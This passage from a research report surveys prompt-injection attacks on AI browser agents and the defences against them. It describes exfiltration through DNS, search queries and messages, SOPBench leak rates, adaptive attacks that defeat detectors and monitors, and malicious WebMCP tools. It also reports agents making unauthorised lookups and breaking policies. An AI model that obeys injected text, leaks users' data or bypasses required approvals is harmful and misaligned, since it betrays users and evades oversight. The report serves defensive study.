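The harm depends on what an attacker can combine with injection. Injection alone let the testers make an agent give false answers. Adding an outgoing request let them leak the contents of the chat. When the agent could also fetch pages with the user's cookies, they obtained personal data from a site where the user was logged in. Another attack quietly logged the user into an account that the attacker controlled, where the user might then enter private information. Trail of Bits reports that the models' training "was not a real obstacle in practice". Lists of approved sites did not stop the leaks either, because the testers could send data out through search queries and DNS lookups.

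One attack began with a hostile direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of their messages, the agent collected contact names or snippets of conversations and sent them out. The message and the private data had the same origin, so a check on what the agent reads would not have detected the attack.

The company's main recommendation is to extend the same-origin policy to agents. The harness would keep a list of the origins whose content has entered the chat, with each file counting as a separate origin, and apply a fixed rule:

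| Origins in the chat | Requests the agent may make |
|---|---|
| None | Any |
| One | Only to that origin |
| Several | None |

This guard is deterministic and needs no model to decide which origin influenced a sentence. It would have stopped the theft from the logged-in site, because an agent that had read the attacker's page could not then have opened another origin. It would also have stopped the Instagram data from reaching an outside server, but not from leaving in another Instagram message. The user's own words also have no origin on the list, so a hostile page that is the only one in the chat could still receive anything the user had typed there.

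The rule would make the agent far less useful. An agent that had opened one retailer's page could not open a second to compare prices. Trail of Bits would treat a web search as content from several origins and allow it only when the list is empty. Read literally, the rule would let the agent search but not open any of the results. This is the most extreme form of label creep, because the whole chat is treated as a single item. Trail of Bits presents the rule as a starting point that needs further research.

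For the short term, the company suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins. That keeps private data out of the chat, but users would have to log in again whenever a task needed one of their accounts. It also suggests narrow tools for individual services, such as one for Gmail, and previews of the exact text the model will receive. It admits that people are unlikely to read long previews.

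### What has changed since the audit

OpenAI has closed ChatGPT Atlas, the browser on which the researchers completed their attack. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported in July that Atlas would close on 9 August, less than a year after its launch, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms the closure. OpenAI moved the agent's abilities into the ChatGPT desktop app, whose built-in browser can visit sites, log into accounts and download files. A separate browser on OpenAI's servers carries out tasks remotely. OpenAI also lists support for multiple tabs among the improvements. The audit's results for Atlas may not apply to the new app, which could be more or less secure.

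Anthropic has changed its extension, now called Claude in Chrome, in ways that affect several of the audit's findings. In August 2026, Anthropic opened it to all paying users and described two added checks in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Trained probes scan what the agent reads for signs of injection, and a classifier compares each proposed action with the user's request and blocks those that do not match. Both checks rely on a model's judgement. They allow the agent to work without the user approving every step, which is now the default in the newer version of its side panel.

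Anthropic tested the extension against attacks from professional red-teamers, who are paid to break into systems. Without the extra checks, the attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% of the time against the later Opus 5. With probes and the classifier, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% did against Claude Fable 5. The probes available in November 2025 had lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only to 16.7%, so most of the improvement comes from newer models and newer checks. These results suggest that the injections Roesner and Kohlbrenner worried about have become much harder to carry out on this product, but they do not cover passive violations.

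Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* shows other changes since the audit. Anthropic has replaced its fixed block on banking sites with a requirement that the agent ask the user's permission before opening a financial site. The extension also now saves side-panel sessions to the user's history, which the audited version did not seem to do. Two other controls add protection by limiting what the agent can do regardless of the model's output. Users can have the password manager 1Password fill in their logins directly, and Anthropic states that the passwords then never enter the model's context. Administrators can restrict the agent to a list of approved sites. Anthropic still warns that the risk is not zero and advises against using the extension for sensitive information.

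Roesner and Kohlbrenner rated Edge as safer largely because Copilot could not act, but Microsoft has since added that ability for some users. According to 凤凰网's *微软Edge浏览器彻底变身！微软把AI深度融入* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's November conference, business users with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence can now ask Copilot Cowork, from Edge's sidebar, to open sites and act across several pages. If Cowork can also read other tabs as freely as the audited Copilot did, it meets the conditions for theft across tabs. Microsoft is also previewing a mode in which agents work in a separate browser window under the organisation's existing permissions. The ordinary Copilot sidebar remains available, although a migration has left some users without it for days, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft pushed Copilot hard in Edge, now some users can't access it*.

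Comet is still on the market too. In September, *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason to abandon the browser* (Cubbins, 2026) reported that Perplexity now charges credits for the feature that lets the agent control the browser. At the end of November, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) described a lawsuit over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works properly. Chrome's agent also remains in use. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) lists it, the agents in Edge and Comet, and Claude in Chrome as possible targets for malicious browser extensions. Brave's Leo and Firefox AI Mode were available, still with limited abilities, when Roesner and Kohlbrenner updated their FAQ in April.

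Chrome changed during the audit. Gemini could not type into a page in the first trials, but by the end of January an update called Auto Browse had given it that ability. If an agent is safe from an attack only because it lacks an ability the attack requires, that protection ends when the vendor adds the ability, and vendors have been adding abilities quickly.

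## Experiments on instructions, model training and detectors

To keep data from different sites separate, three products in the audit relied on the model's refusals. A few manual trials cannot show how often such refusals fail. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues published SOPBench, a set of tests that measures the failure rate over tens of thousands of runs.

### How SOPBench works

Each test pairs a source page that holds private information with a sink page where other people can read whatever the agent writes. The ten kinds of source are an online shop, a bank, an airline, an email account, a calendar, a messaging service, a recruitment portal, a document workspace, a health insurer and a pharmacy. The five sinks imitate X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, for a total of 50 pairings. GPT-5.4 generated nearly all the pages, so the tests put no real user's data at risk. The researchers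 also saved copies of a few real pages.

The user first asks the agent to do an ordinary task involving private information on the source page, then opens the sink and asks for another, such as replying to a comment. An attacker has added text to the sink meant to make the agent write the private information there. On Google Forms the attacker can own the whole form, while on a site like Reddit or GitHub the attacker is a user who can post. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted, so the rates exclude partial leaks.

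Wang and colleagues tested five browsers with six models in total. They ran two older research systems, VisualWebArena and SeeAct, and a current open-source browser, BrowserOS, with three models each, 100 times per browser-model pairing. They had to operate the two commercial products, Comet and ChatGPT Atlas, by hand, so they ran each of those pairings only three times. They tested all five browsers against hand-written injections, and the open-source ones also against injections that a program had refined over several rounds by keeping the versions that worked best.

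### How often agents leaked data

With GPT-5.4 and the hand-written injections, BrowserOS leaked data in 3% to 100% of runs, depending on which site the data came from and which site it went to. The rate was lowest for data going from the recruitment portal to Reddit, and it was 100% for Google Forms with nine of the ten sources. Averaged over all the sources, BrowserOS leaked data in 20% of runs on Reddit, 45% on Discord, 54% on X and 98% on Google Forms. Forms exist to collect information, so a request for personal details may look more normal there than in a Reddit thread.

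The refined injections raised the average success rate on Reddit to above 50%, and the rate for the recruitment portal and Reddit rose from 3% to 49%. Hand-written injections succeeded between 40% and 98% of the time on saved copies of real pages, so the high rates are not limited to the synthetic pages. SOPGuard, which the same researchers built into BrowserOS, cut the rate to zero in these tests.

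The commercial browsers leaked at similar rates. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data to the attacker in 99 of 150 runs. Comet did so in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results for single pairings are weak evidence, because three leaks in three runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 37%. The totals are more reliable, and they show that injections written to suit the page got past Comet's model, which had refused the simpler ones in the audit.

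Wang and colleagues suggest that protections like BrowserOS's built-in warning about prompt injection may explain why newer browsers leaked less than older ones. With GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, SeeAct leaked more than 80% of the time in 32 of the 50 pairings, and BrowserOS did so in 21. But the researchers never switched the warning off, so nobody knows how much of the difference comes from the warning and how much from the many other differences between the systems. The three open-source systems even change places from one pairing to another when all of them run GPT-5.4:

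| System | Pharmacy data leaked to Reddit | Bank data leaked to Google Forms |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 95% | 93% |
| VisualWebArena | 59% | 43% |
| BrowserOS | 5% | 100% |

If the warning explains the 5%, it did nothing comparable for the form.

### Leaks without an attacker

Wang and colleagues also tested BrowserOS for passive violations, using sink pages that displayed the source in an embedded frame. When the user asked the agent to do something like summarize the whole page, it leaked data from the frame in every run, with all three models and every pairing tested. These leaks involve no prompt injection, so neither a warning about injection nor an injection detector addresses them.

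The user comes close to requesting the leak, though, by asking for everything on the page. When the user visited the source and the sink one after the other, and neither page contained injected text, the researchers saw no leaks. The 100% rate therefore applies to one page layout and one kind of request, and it is weak evidence of how often agents leak data by mistake in ordinary browsing.

Other experiments outside the browser show models breaking written rules when nobody is attacking them. Palumbo and colleagues gave three models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The models' instructions contained the company's rules, such as those on refunds and cancellations, and a guard in code enforced a translated version of the same rules. Each model tried each task four times with the guard running. The guard blocked at least one action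 in 33 of the 150 combinations of model and task for the airline, and in 72 of the 342 for the shop. Some of these blocks may have been errors in the translation, but the average success rate still rose with the guard, from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop, because a blocked agent received an explanation and could try again.

In another of their experiments, agents running GPT-4.1 had to get a supervisor's approval before looking up drug labels. The agents made 40 unauthorised lookups in 15 trials when restrained only by instructions, and none with the guard. They reached the correct answer in all 15 trials either way.

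### Written warnings tested on their own

In November 2026, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues ran the same agent with and without a warning to measure the warning's effect (*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*). They placed pop-ups on copies of ten real websites. Each pop-up looked like an ordinary notice, but its button led to a file download, a false sign-in page or a page asking for permissions. An attack succeeded if the agent requested the file, typed something into the sign-in page or granted the permission. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent follows injected content in general, but does not track whether data moves from one site to another.

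The researchers tested two agents, both running Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model. One received a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields, and the other received only the screenshot. Three of the defences were written warnings to disregard injections, ignore pop-ups or reject instructions that conflicted with the user's goal. They came from earlier studies called VPI-Bench, Pop-ups and WASP. The fourth, in-context defence, gave the model four worked examples of careful reasoning. The researchers ran each defence 540 times per agent with fixed pop-ups, then another 540 times with pop-ups from an attacker who knew how the defence worked and had up to ten tries at each page.

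| Defence | Page list and screenshot, fixed attack | Page list and screenshot, adapted attack | Screenshot only, fixed attack | Screenshot only, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| VPI-Bench warning | 89.4% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| Pop-ups warning | 91.9% | 94.8% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| WASP warning | 93.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| Worked examples | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

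None of the three warnings made the attacks succeed less often, even when the attacks were not designed to get around them. The agent that saw only screenshots did slightly worse with a warning. The worked examples helped that agent a lot, because they led it to dismiss pop-ups similar to those in the examples. The examples had also demonstrated refusing to enter a password, and the agent resisted fake sign-in pages more than half the time, even after the attacker adapted. The same examples did not help the other agent.

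These pop-ups are hard for any instruction to handle, because their text is harmless and the agent can't see where the button leads. When Zhang and colleagues tried older pop-ups that openly stated the malicious request, several of the defences they tested cut the attack success rate to almost zero. A guard in the browser, unlike the agent, could read the button's address in the page's code and check it before the agent clicks.

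A warning written specifically against leaks did equally poorly in a small test by Palumbo and colleagues. An agent running GPT-4.1-mini had access to classified files and an email tool, and was instructed not to send secrets out. Injected text in a document still got it to email top-secret material to an outsider in all five trials. Three versions of a fixed policy each stopped the attack all five times. This is limited evidence, since the test covered only five trials of one attack on a small model.

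### Repeating the user's request

Another kind of prompt safeguard reminds the model of the user's request instead of giving it security rules. AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents that use tools such as email and banking functions, includes a defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. Palumbo and colleagues tested this defence alone and together with three guards outside the agent. This is the most direct comparison of prompting with enforcement, but the agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and did not use a browser. The attack was a standard one that did not adapt to the defences.

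In the simplest guard, a tool filter, a model read the user's request and picked the tools the agent would need, and code blocked the others. The second guard, strict information-flow control, blocked any important action once the agent had read untrusted content. The third, a provenance policy, checked where each action's details came from, such as the recipient of a payment, and whether the user had asked for that kind of action. It could allow an action even after the agent had read untrusted content. The researchers tested each arrangement five times on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones.

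| Guard | Attacks succeeding | Attacks succeeding, request repeated | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks completed, request repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 14.1% | 79.0% | 83.7% |
| Tool filter | 4.2% | 3.1% | 72.4% | 73.4% |
| Provenance policy | 1.7% | 0.9% | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| Information-flow control | 1.5% | 0.6% | 32.2% | 33.2% |

Repeating the request nearly halved the number of successful attacks, and the agent also completed more ordinary tasks. It helped when combined with each of the guards too, but on its own it still let through about one attack in seven. The provenance policy let through fewer than one in a hundred but reduced task completion by 21 percentage points. Strict information-flow control was no safer in practice and reduced task completion by 50 points, because of the label creep that theory predicts.

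The benchmark counts some attacks as successful even if the agent only attempts the attacker's action. When Palumbo and colleagues excluded attempts that the guard had fully blocked, the attack success rate for the provenance policy with the repeated request fell to 0.2%. The remaining successes were in the agent's written answer to the user, which the guard did not check.

The tool filter result may be the most interesting one in the table for someone choosing between the two approaches. The filter lowered task completion by about 10 points and stopped most of the attacks that the repeated request had missed. This probably would not carry over to a browser, since a browser agent needs the same few tools, such as clicking and typing, for nearly everything it does.

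### Detectors

Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on SOPBench's sink pages. For each of the five sites, they gave each detector 100 pages with injected text and 100 clean pages from the real web. The table gives averages over the sites, with the range in brackets.

| Detector | Attacks missed | False alarms on clean pages |
|---|---|---|
| WebSentinel | 0.2% (0–1%) | 26% (6–44%) |
| WARD | 0.6% (0–2%) | 33% (26–47%) |
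| PromptArmor | 4% (0–18%) | 29% (12–44%) |
| BrowseSafe | 55% (41–64%) | 28% (7–39%) |
| DataSentinel | 79% (27–100%) | 22% (0–85%) |

The best detectors missed almost no injected pages, but they flagged about a quarter to a third of clean ones. At WebSentinel's average rate, an agent that opened ten clean pages would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms were independent. A user interrupted on nearly every task would probably turn the detector off. SOPBench's pages are mostly synthetic and the clean pages were real, so a detector may have been reacting to differences other than the injected text.

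How well a detector works also depends heavily on the attack. WARD caught at least 98% of the injected pages on every site in SOPBench. Against the harmless-looking pop-ups in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, its larger version lowered the attack success rate only from 89.3% to 87.0% for the agent with the page list. Three other detectors raised no alarms on those pop-ups.

SnapGuard, which looks for visual signs of injection in screenshots, did much better at first, cutting the attack success rate to 15.9% for the same agent. But nearly all its alarms came from a measure of image complexity, and the attack success rate rose to 80.6% once the attacker adapted.

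Zhang and colleagues then trained WARD on their own attack pages. The retrained detector stopped every fixed attack, but it also flagged 76.7% of legitimate pop-ups for the agent with the page list, up from 1.1%. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general.

Another approach checks the agent's actions and ignores the page's text. DeAction and Chrome's User Alignment Critic both use a model to judge whether each proposed action fits the user's task. With DeAction in place, the adapted attacks still succeeded in 74.1% of runs against the agent with the page list and 88.3% against the agent with screenshots only. DeAction also raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs of the agent with the page list. These tests used Qwen3-VL-8B in place of DeAction's original model, so a stronger model might stop more attacks and raise fewer false alarms.

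### Labels, stripping and a model's judgement

The evidence so far favours fixed rules over a model's judgement, but for some attacks it favours the model's judgement. WebMCP is a draft web standard that lets a page offer tools to an agent, such as a "check out" function on a shop's site. An advertising script on the page runs in the same origin as the shop's own code, so it can offer tools too. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such a script offers a tool designed to make the agent send out the user's data.

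One study compared three safeguards against instructions that an attacker placed either in a tool's description or in the content the tool returned. The first was a trust label that the browser attached to each tool, based on who had registered it and how it behaved. The second was a fixed rule that removed the text supplied by the tool, regardless of its content. In the third, a quarantined model read the text and decided whether to pass it to the model that could act.

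| Safeguard | Attacks succeeding through descriptions | Attacks succeeding through returned content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Labels | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Stripping by rule | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Quarantined model | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

The labels made almost no difference. They correctly showed that the tool came from the shop's origin, so the agent had no reason to distrust it. The browser's fixed rules did solve a separate problem by preventing the script from replacing or removing the shop's own tools. The script succeeded in all 20 attempts without the rules and failed in all 20 with them.

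Stripping the text worked well for returned content but less well for tool descriptions, because the agent could still see the tool's name and sometimes chose the tool from its name alone. In a further test, attacks got past the stripping rule 70% of the time when the tool's name matched an essential step of the task and never when the name was irrelevant. The quarantined model stopped all of these attacks.

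Lee and colleagues found no clear loss of usefulness. The agent completed 56 of 80 tasks with the quarantined model and 61 with no attack or defence, a difference that could be due to chance. Under attack without a defence, it completed 66. One of the malicious tools happened to lead the agent through a checkout, so task completion during an attack can be a misleading measure of how much a defence reduces usefulness.

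The quarantined model had scored perfectly, but an attacker who knew its instructions got past it in 15 of 16 cases, usually after a single revision. The model judged tool descriptions well, so the attacker moved the attack into a part of the tool that the model did not examine but that still influenced the agent. To close this gap, Lee and colleagues propose a fixed rule that would stop the agent from using any tool until all the tool's visible details have been checked.

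### Training against attackers who adapt

Spotlighting, which Chrome uses, marks untrusted text to help the model separate instructions from data. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines it with strengthened instructions and a detector. Instruction-hierarchy training changes the model itself by rewarding it for obeying the higher-ranking source when instructions conflict. The developer ranks above the user, and the user ranks above a web page.

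Both methods can look strong against a fixed set of attacks but fail against attacks designed to defeat them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed new attacks with knowledge of each defence, using methods that included reinforcement learning, random search and help from people. According to Zhang and colleagues, these attacks bypassed all 12 defences tested against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. Palumbo and colleagues also cite work in which adaptive attackers got past instruction-hierarchy training and two related methods.

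Even so, the newest models resist injection far better than those of early 2026. *Prompt Injection Robustness* restates the browser results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report that accompanied the April release of Claude Mythos Preview. It reports that without Anthropic's extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 55.4% against Sonnet 4.6, but only once in 148 tests against Mythos Preview. Adding the safeguards lowered the rates to 7.4%, 4.1% and zero.

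Opus 5 followed in July, and Anthropic reported its largest gains in resistance to injection in coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded against browser agents using Opus 5 across 129 scenarios, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3% on tests of that kind. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who made 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.8% against Claude Fable 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this comparison does not show how often attacks succeed. Newer models have since come out, including Fable 5.2 in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

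A single-attempt success rate can understate the risk from a persistent attacker. VentureBeat reports that one attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was controlling a computer through its screen. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent trials, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. Some cases must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, which supports the suspicion that a model's failures cluster.

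The success rate also depends on who is attacking. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its browser extension with an automated attacker that combined many known techniques. PYMNTS reports a success rate of 1% and describes this as a meaningful risk. In Anthropic's later tests by professional red-teamers, the rate for Opus 4.5 was 16.7%, even with the probes available in November 2025. The two set-ups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is a reason not to rely on any single figure.

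On these numbers, training now prevents most of the failures that deterministic guards were meant to prevent, at least for injection attacks on the best models. SOPBench's results come from older models. Sonnet 4.6, which leaked data in 61% of its runs in Comet, also failed more than half of Anthropic's browser tests, so a model like Opus 5 would probably score much better on SOPBench too, though no one has tested this. The vendors' figures don't cover leaks that happen without an attacker. Small open-weight models that people can run on their own computers also remain easy to hijack. Attacks that Zhang and colleagues developed against Qwen3-VL-8B worked unchanged on two other such models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, between 84% and 95% of the time.

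### What prompt-based safeguards cost

No one has measured how a written warning affects the number of ordinary tasks a browser agent completes. Wang and colleagues left BrowserOS's warning on throughout, and Zhang and colleagues reported how their four prompt-level defences performed under attack but not how they affected ordinary tasks. A warning could well reduce the number of tasks completed, because an agent that has learned to ignore pop-ups may also ignore a cookie notice or a security check it must deal with before continuing.

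The only measurement comes from AgentDojo, where repeating the user's request raised task completion by almost five percentage points. This suggests that a reminder can help keep an agent on task, but a reminder is quite different from a rule that forbids certain actions. The result may not hold for newer models, which are less likely to stray from the task.

A 200-token warning that the model processes at each of 20 steps adds 4,000 input tokens to a task, which costs about three cents at Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens. The extra processing time should also be small, although none of these experiments measured it.

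Palumbo and colleagues measured how much time the guards added to runs that already used the repeated request. The average AgentDojo run took 5.9 seconds with the repeated request alone, 7.7 seconds with the provenance policy and 10.2 seconds with strict information-flow control. For the provenance policy, the mean increase was 30% but the median was about 6%, so a minority of runs must account for most of the delay. In their other experiments, part of the extra time came from agents trying again after the guard blocked an action.

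## Guards that limit which sites and requests an agent can reach

Even the best models sometimes follow injected instructions. The damage then depends on which sites the agent can open and what it can do there. Several guards restrict both in code.

The simplest guard is a domain allowlist, a fixed list of the sites an agent may contact. Vardanyan, who spent a year running a browser agent in production, recommends one. An agent that copies customer records into Salesforce, for example, would have network access only to the customer database and Salesforce. An attempt to send the records to another server would fail even if the model followed injected instructions to do so. Vardanyan would also replace general-purpose agents with specialised ones, such as a LinkedIn researcher that cannot open the user's email.

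Vardanyan also recommends that code block clicks on elements whose text contains words like "refund", "delete" or "transfer" until the user confirms. This guard is easier to get around, because the page's author chooses that text and can label a payment button "Continue". Vardanyan notes that even well-known sites have buttons with no label the agent can read.

Vardanyan bases this advice on experience and did not measure how many attacks an allowlist stops or how many ordinary tasks it blocks. An allowlist suits an agent that does one job on a few known sites, but not a general-purpose browser, because nobody knows in advance which sites the user's next request will need.

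### Chrome's origin sets

Chrome's developers designed the browser to build a new list of allowed origins for each task. Parker gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients from one site and fills a shopping basket on another. Gemini plans the task and proposes origins, and a gating function decides whether each one is relevant. The gating function never sees the content of web pages, so text on a page cannot directly influence its decision.

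The design sorts approved origins into read-only ones, whose pages the agent may read, and read-writable ones, where it may also click and type. In the example, the recipe site could be read-only, while the supermarket would have to be read-writable. The browser withholds content from all other origins, including frames embedded in approved pages. If the recipe page carries an advertisement from an unrelated origin, only the user sees it.

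The sets of origins can grow during the task. If Gemini tries to open a new origin, or a page tries to send the browser to one, a model checks whether the origin is relevant. Chrome also applies a fixed rule that restricts any web address Gemini writes itself to known, public ones. Without this rule, an attacker could get Gemini to put a card number into an address, and requesting that address would send the number to the attacker's server.

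A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or rejects each action before the browser performs it, based on whether the action serves the user's goal. The Critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. After a rejection, Gemini can revise its plan, and after repeated rejections, it can return control to the user.

This isolation makes the Critic harder to manipulate, but Parker claims only that web content cannot poison it directly. The action it examines still comes from a model that has read the page. The Critic also has less context than the planner, so a proposal to type a number into a field may look reasonable because the Critic cannot see where the number came from.

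Chrome asks for the user's approval before the agent signs in with a saved password or opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services. The agent also "will try to" pause before purchases, messages and other consequential actions.

| Question | What decides |
|---|---|
| Is this origin relevant to the task? | A model |
| Is this content from an approved origin? | Code |
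| Is an address written by the model known and public? | Code |
| Is this site on the sensitive list? | Code, then the user |
| Does this action serve the user's goal? | A model |
| Does this page contain an injection? | A model |

The code therefore enforces a boundary that a model has drawn.

### What Chrome ships

According to Parker, the first version tracked only the read-writable set and had no separate list of readable origins, which would have hidden unrelated frames from the agent. This is consistent with Roesner and Kohlbrenner's audit, in which Chrome with Gemini read cross-origin frames in early 2026.

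The source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, gives a more detailed picture. In a version available in June 2026, the browser runs these checks when the agent tries to move to another page:

1. An employer's policy can allow or block the address outright.
2. A fixed safety list can allow or block the move.
3. If the new page has the same origin as the current one, the agent may proceed.
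4. If the new site is on the sensitive list, the browser asks the user, unless the user has already approved that origin.
5. If the task already has permission for the origin, the agent may proceed.

A new origin that isn't sensitive reaches the end of this list without a decision. Depending on the settings, the browser then lets the agent proceed, asks the user or requests a decision from Google's server. Chromium's default settings turn on the prompts for sensitive sites but turn off confirmation of new origins, so the agent proceeds. Chromium's comments on the settings also describe a "dark launch" mode, off by default, in which the browser asks the server about a new origin and records the answer without acting on it.

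Chrome's users may still get a relevance check despite these defaults, because Google can change such settings remotely. The check may also run on Google's servers, where outsiders cannot inspect it, before the server sends the browser an action. The browser treats origins named in the server's instructions as permitted, and the data for each task can include a set of added writable origins.

The code also handles an attack in which a page changes after a check. The action fails if the tab has moved to a different origin by the time permission arrives. But the guard's own code can have bugs. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (July 2026) lists a high-severity flaw in "Actor", the component that contains these checks. Google's staff found that Actor did not sufficiently validate untrusted input. The entry does not show whether an attacker could have used the flaw to get past the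 origin limits.

Google does not appear to have published a success rate for any of these defences. In *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security*, Bawa (2026) hoped to share more details as the features reached users. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported that the team was adjusting the defences in response to real use and had built more sets of test attacks, but gave no results. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the same Critic, origin limits and approvals, along with rules that businesses can set to stop sensitive data from leaving. Berschadski writes that the Critic "vetoes the action instantly" if an injection tries to hijack the agent, but the Critic is a model, so it will presumably miss some attacks.

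Google probably has these figures, because Parker describes automated attacks whose success rate guides engineering changes. Parker's design document is still useful without them, because it identifies which checks are code, states that the first version is incomplete and gives outside testers specific claims to attack. Google pays up to $20,000 for such attacks. However, the document cannot show how often the gating function admits an irrelevant site or refuses one the user needs. Experiments can measure these errors, but the published ones test research prototypes that few people use.

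### Checking requests instead of clicks

Permission to write on a site covers both posting a comment and deleting a project. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension that can distinguish these actions. It checks the HTTP requests the browser sends to websites, not the clicks that produced them.

Clicks are a poor basis for a rule. A click at a given point on the screen may open an email on one page and delete one on another. In a preliminary test, Meng and colleagues barred an agent from navigating directly to the site Hacker News. The agent searched for it on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. Requests are more informative, because an action that changes something on a website normally has to send one to the site's server. On GitLab, for example, a POST request to a particular address adds a login key to the user's account, whichever button triggered it.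 (Browsers generally use GET requests to fetch pages and POST requests to submit data.)

The guard still needs to know what each request means. Meng and colleagues propose that every website publish an "agent sitemap", which matches requests to named actions. The site's developers or another trusted party would then write policies for those actions. The researchers illustrate this with Amazon:

| Request | Action | Policy |
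|---|---|---|
| GET, cart page | View the cart | Allow |
| POST, cart address | Change the cart | Allow |
| POST, order address | Place the order | Allow if the total is within the limit |

To apply the spending limit, the extension reads the total from the checkout page. An agent with a $50 limit could still place two orders of $49, so a policy can also limit the number of orders.

For each task, a model reads the user's request, identifies the sites involved and picks the smallest set of policies that would let the agent finish. It does this before the agent opens any page, so injected text cannot influence the choice. The user reviews the policies and can change them. Code then enforces them for the whole session and blocks requests to all other domains, except supporting ones such as a site's image servers.

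This protection depends on websites to write and maintain their sitemaps. Meng and colleagues wrote GitLab's sitemap by hand, covering 51 project functions, and its maintainers would have to update it whenever the site changed. If a sitemap omits a sensitive action or describes it wrongly, the agent is no safer there than without the guard. CELLMATE also does not check WebSockets, connections that many sites use for live updates.

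### How well CELLMATE works

Meng and colleagues tested policy selection on 209 shopping, travel and software-development tasks. Two researchers had labelled each task with the smallest sufficient set of policies. In 37 of the tasks, the model also had to extract details such as a spending limit.

| Model | Correct policies | Correct policies and details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 207 of 209 (99%) | 36 of 37 (97%) |
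| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 204 of 209 (98%) | 31 of 37 (84%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 201 of 209 (96%) | 32 of 37 (86%) |

In a separate test, the models had to identify the sites a task required. They were right at least 99% of the time when the request named one or more sites, except that GPT-5.1 scored 93% on requests that named only one.

In one case, a model granted permission to create a board on the shopping site Shein but not to rename it, although the user wanted both, so the agent could not have finished the task. In other cases, the model granted more than the task needed, which gives an attacker more permissions to exploit. Meng and colleagues do not report how many errors were of each kind.

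These accuracy figures may also make the system look more accurate than it is, because the researchers rewrote the tasks to name the site and state clear constraints. If a user asks the agent to "purchase a coffee maker" without naming a shop, CELLMATE grants no permissions. That is safe, but many people would want the agent to choose the shop.

To test security, Meng and colleagues used GitLab tasks from WASP, an existing set of injection tests. The user asked the agent to comment on an issue or upvote it, and the model correctly selected permission to read and write issues. WASP's injections seldom succeeded against the models the researchers tried, so they wrote 12 scripts that attempted the attackers' goals directly, as if the injections had worked. CELLMATE blocked all 12 scripts, which included attempts to delete projects, steal access tokens and add an attacker's login key.

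Scripting the attacks is a good way to test a deterministic guard because the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the injection is. Repeating the same 12 scripts would add little, since both the scripts and the guard follow fixed rules. The main uncertainty is how CELLMATE would handle other attacks. The selection favoured CELLMATE because every script needed an action that the policy prohibited. The researchers left out WASP's attacks on Reddit, most of which involve phishing or harassment, because those attacks work by posting comments, which the user's task requires the agent to do.

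Meng and colleagues did not measure how many tasks an agent completes with CELLMATE running. The policy-selection errors suggest that a small share of tasks would fail because the agent lacked permission. Nobody has tested whether the guard also blocks background requests that pages need.

They measured delay with a script that made 11 page visits on GitLab. The visits took 13.9 seconds without the guard, 14.9 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.0 seconds with 300 entries, an overhead of 7% to 15%, or 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per visit. A step took 6.8 seconds on average in one of Vardanyan's shopping tests, so the same delay would add only about 1–3% to an agent's running time. These figures exclude the time for the model to select policies and for the user to review them.

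### A rule for read-only tasks

Lan and Kaul (2026), in *The Cognitive Firewall*, test a simpler rule that doesn't require websites to publish anything. Before a request goes out, their Origin Guard checks that the destination is on a list of allowed domains for the task and that the type of request suits what the user asked for. If the user only wants information, such as a summary of a support ticket, the guard blocks requests that change something, even on an allowed site.

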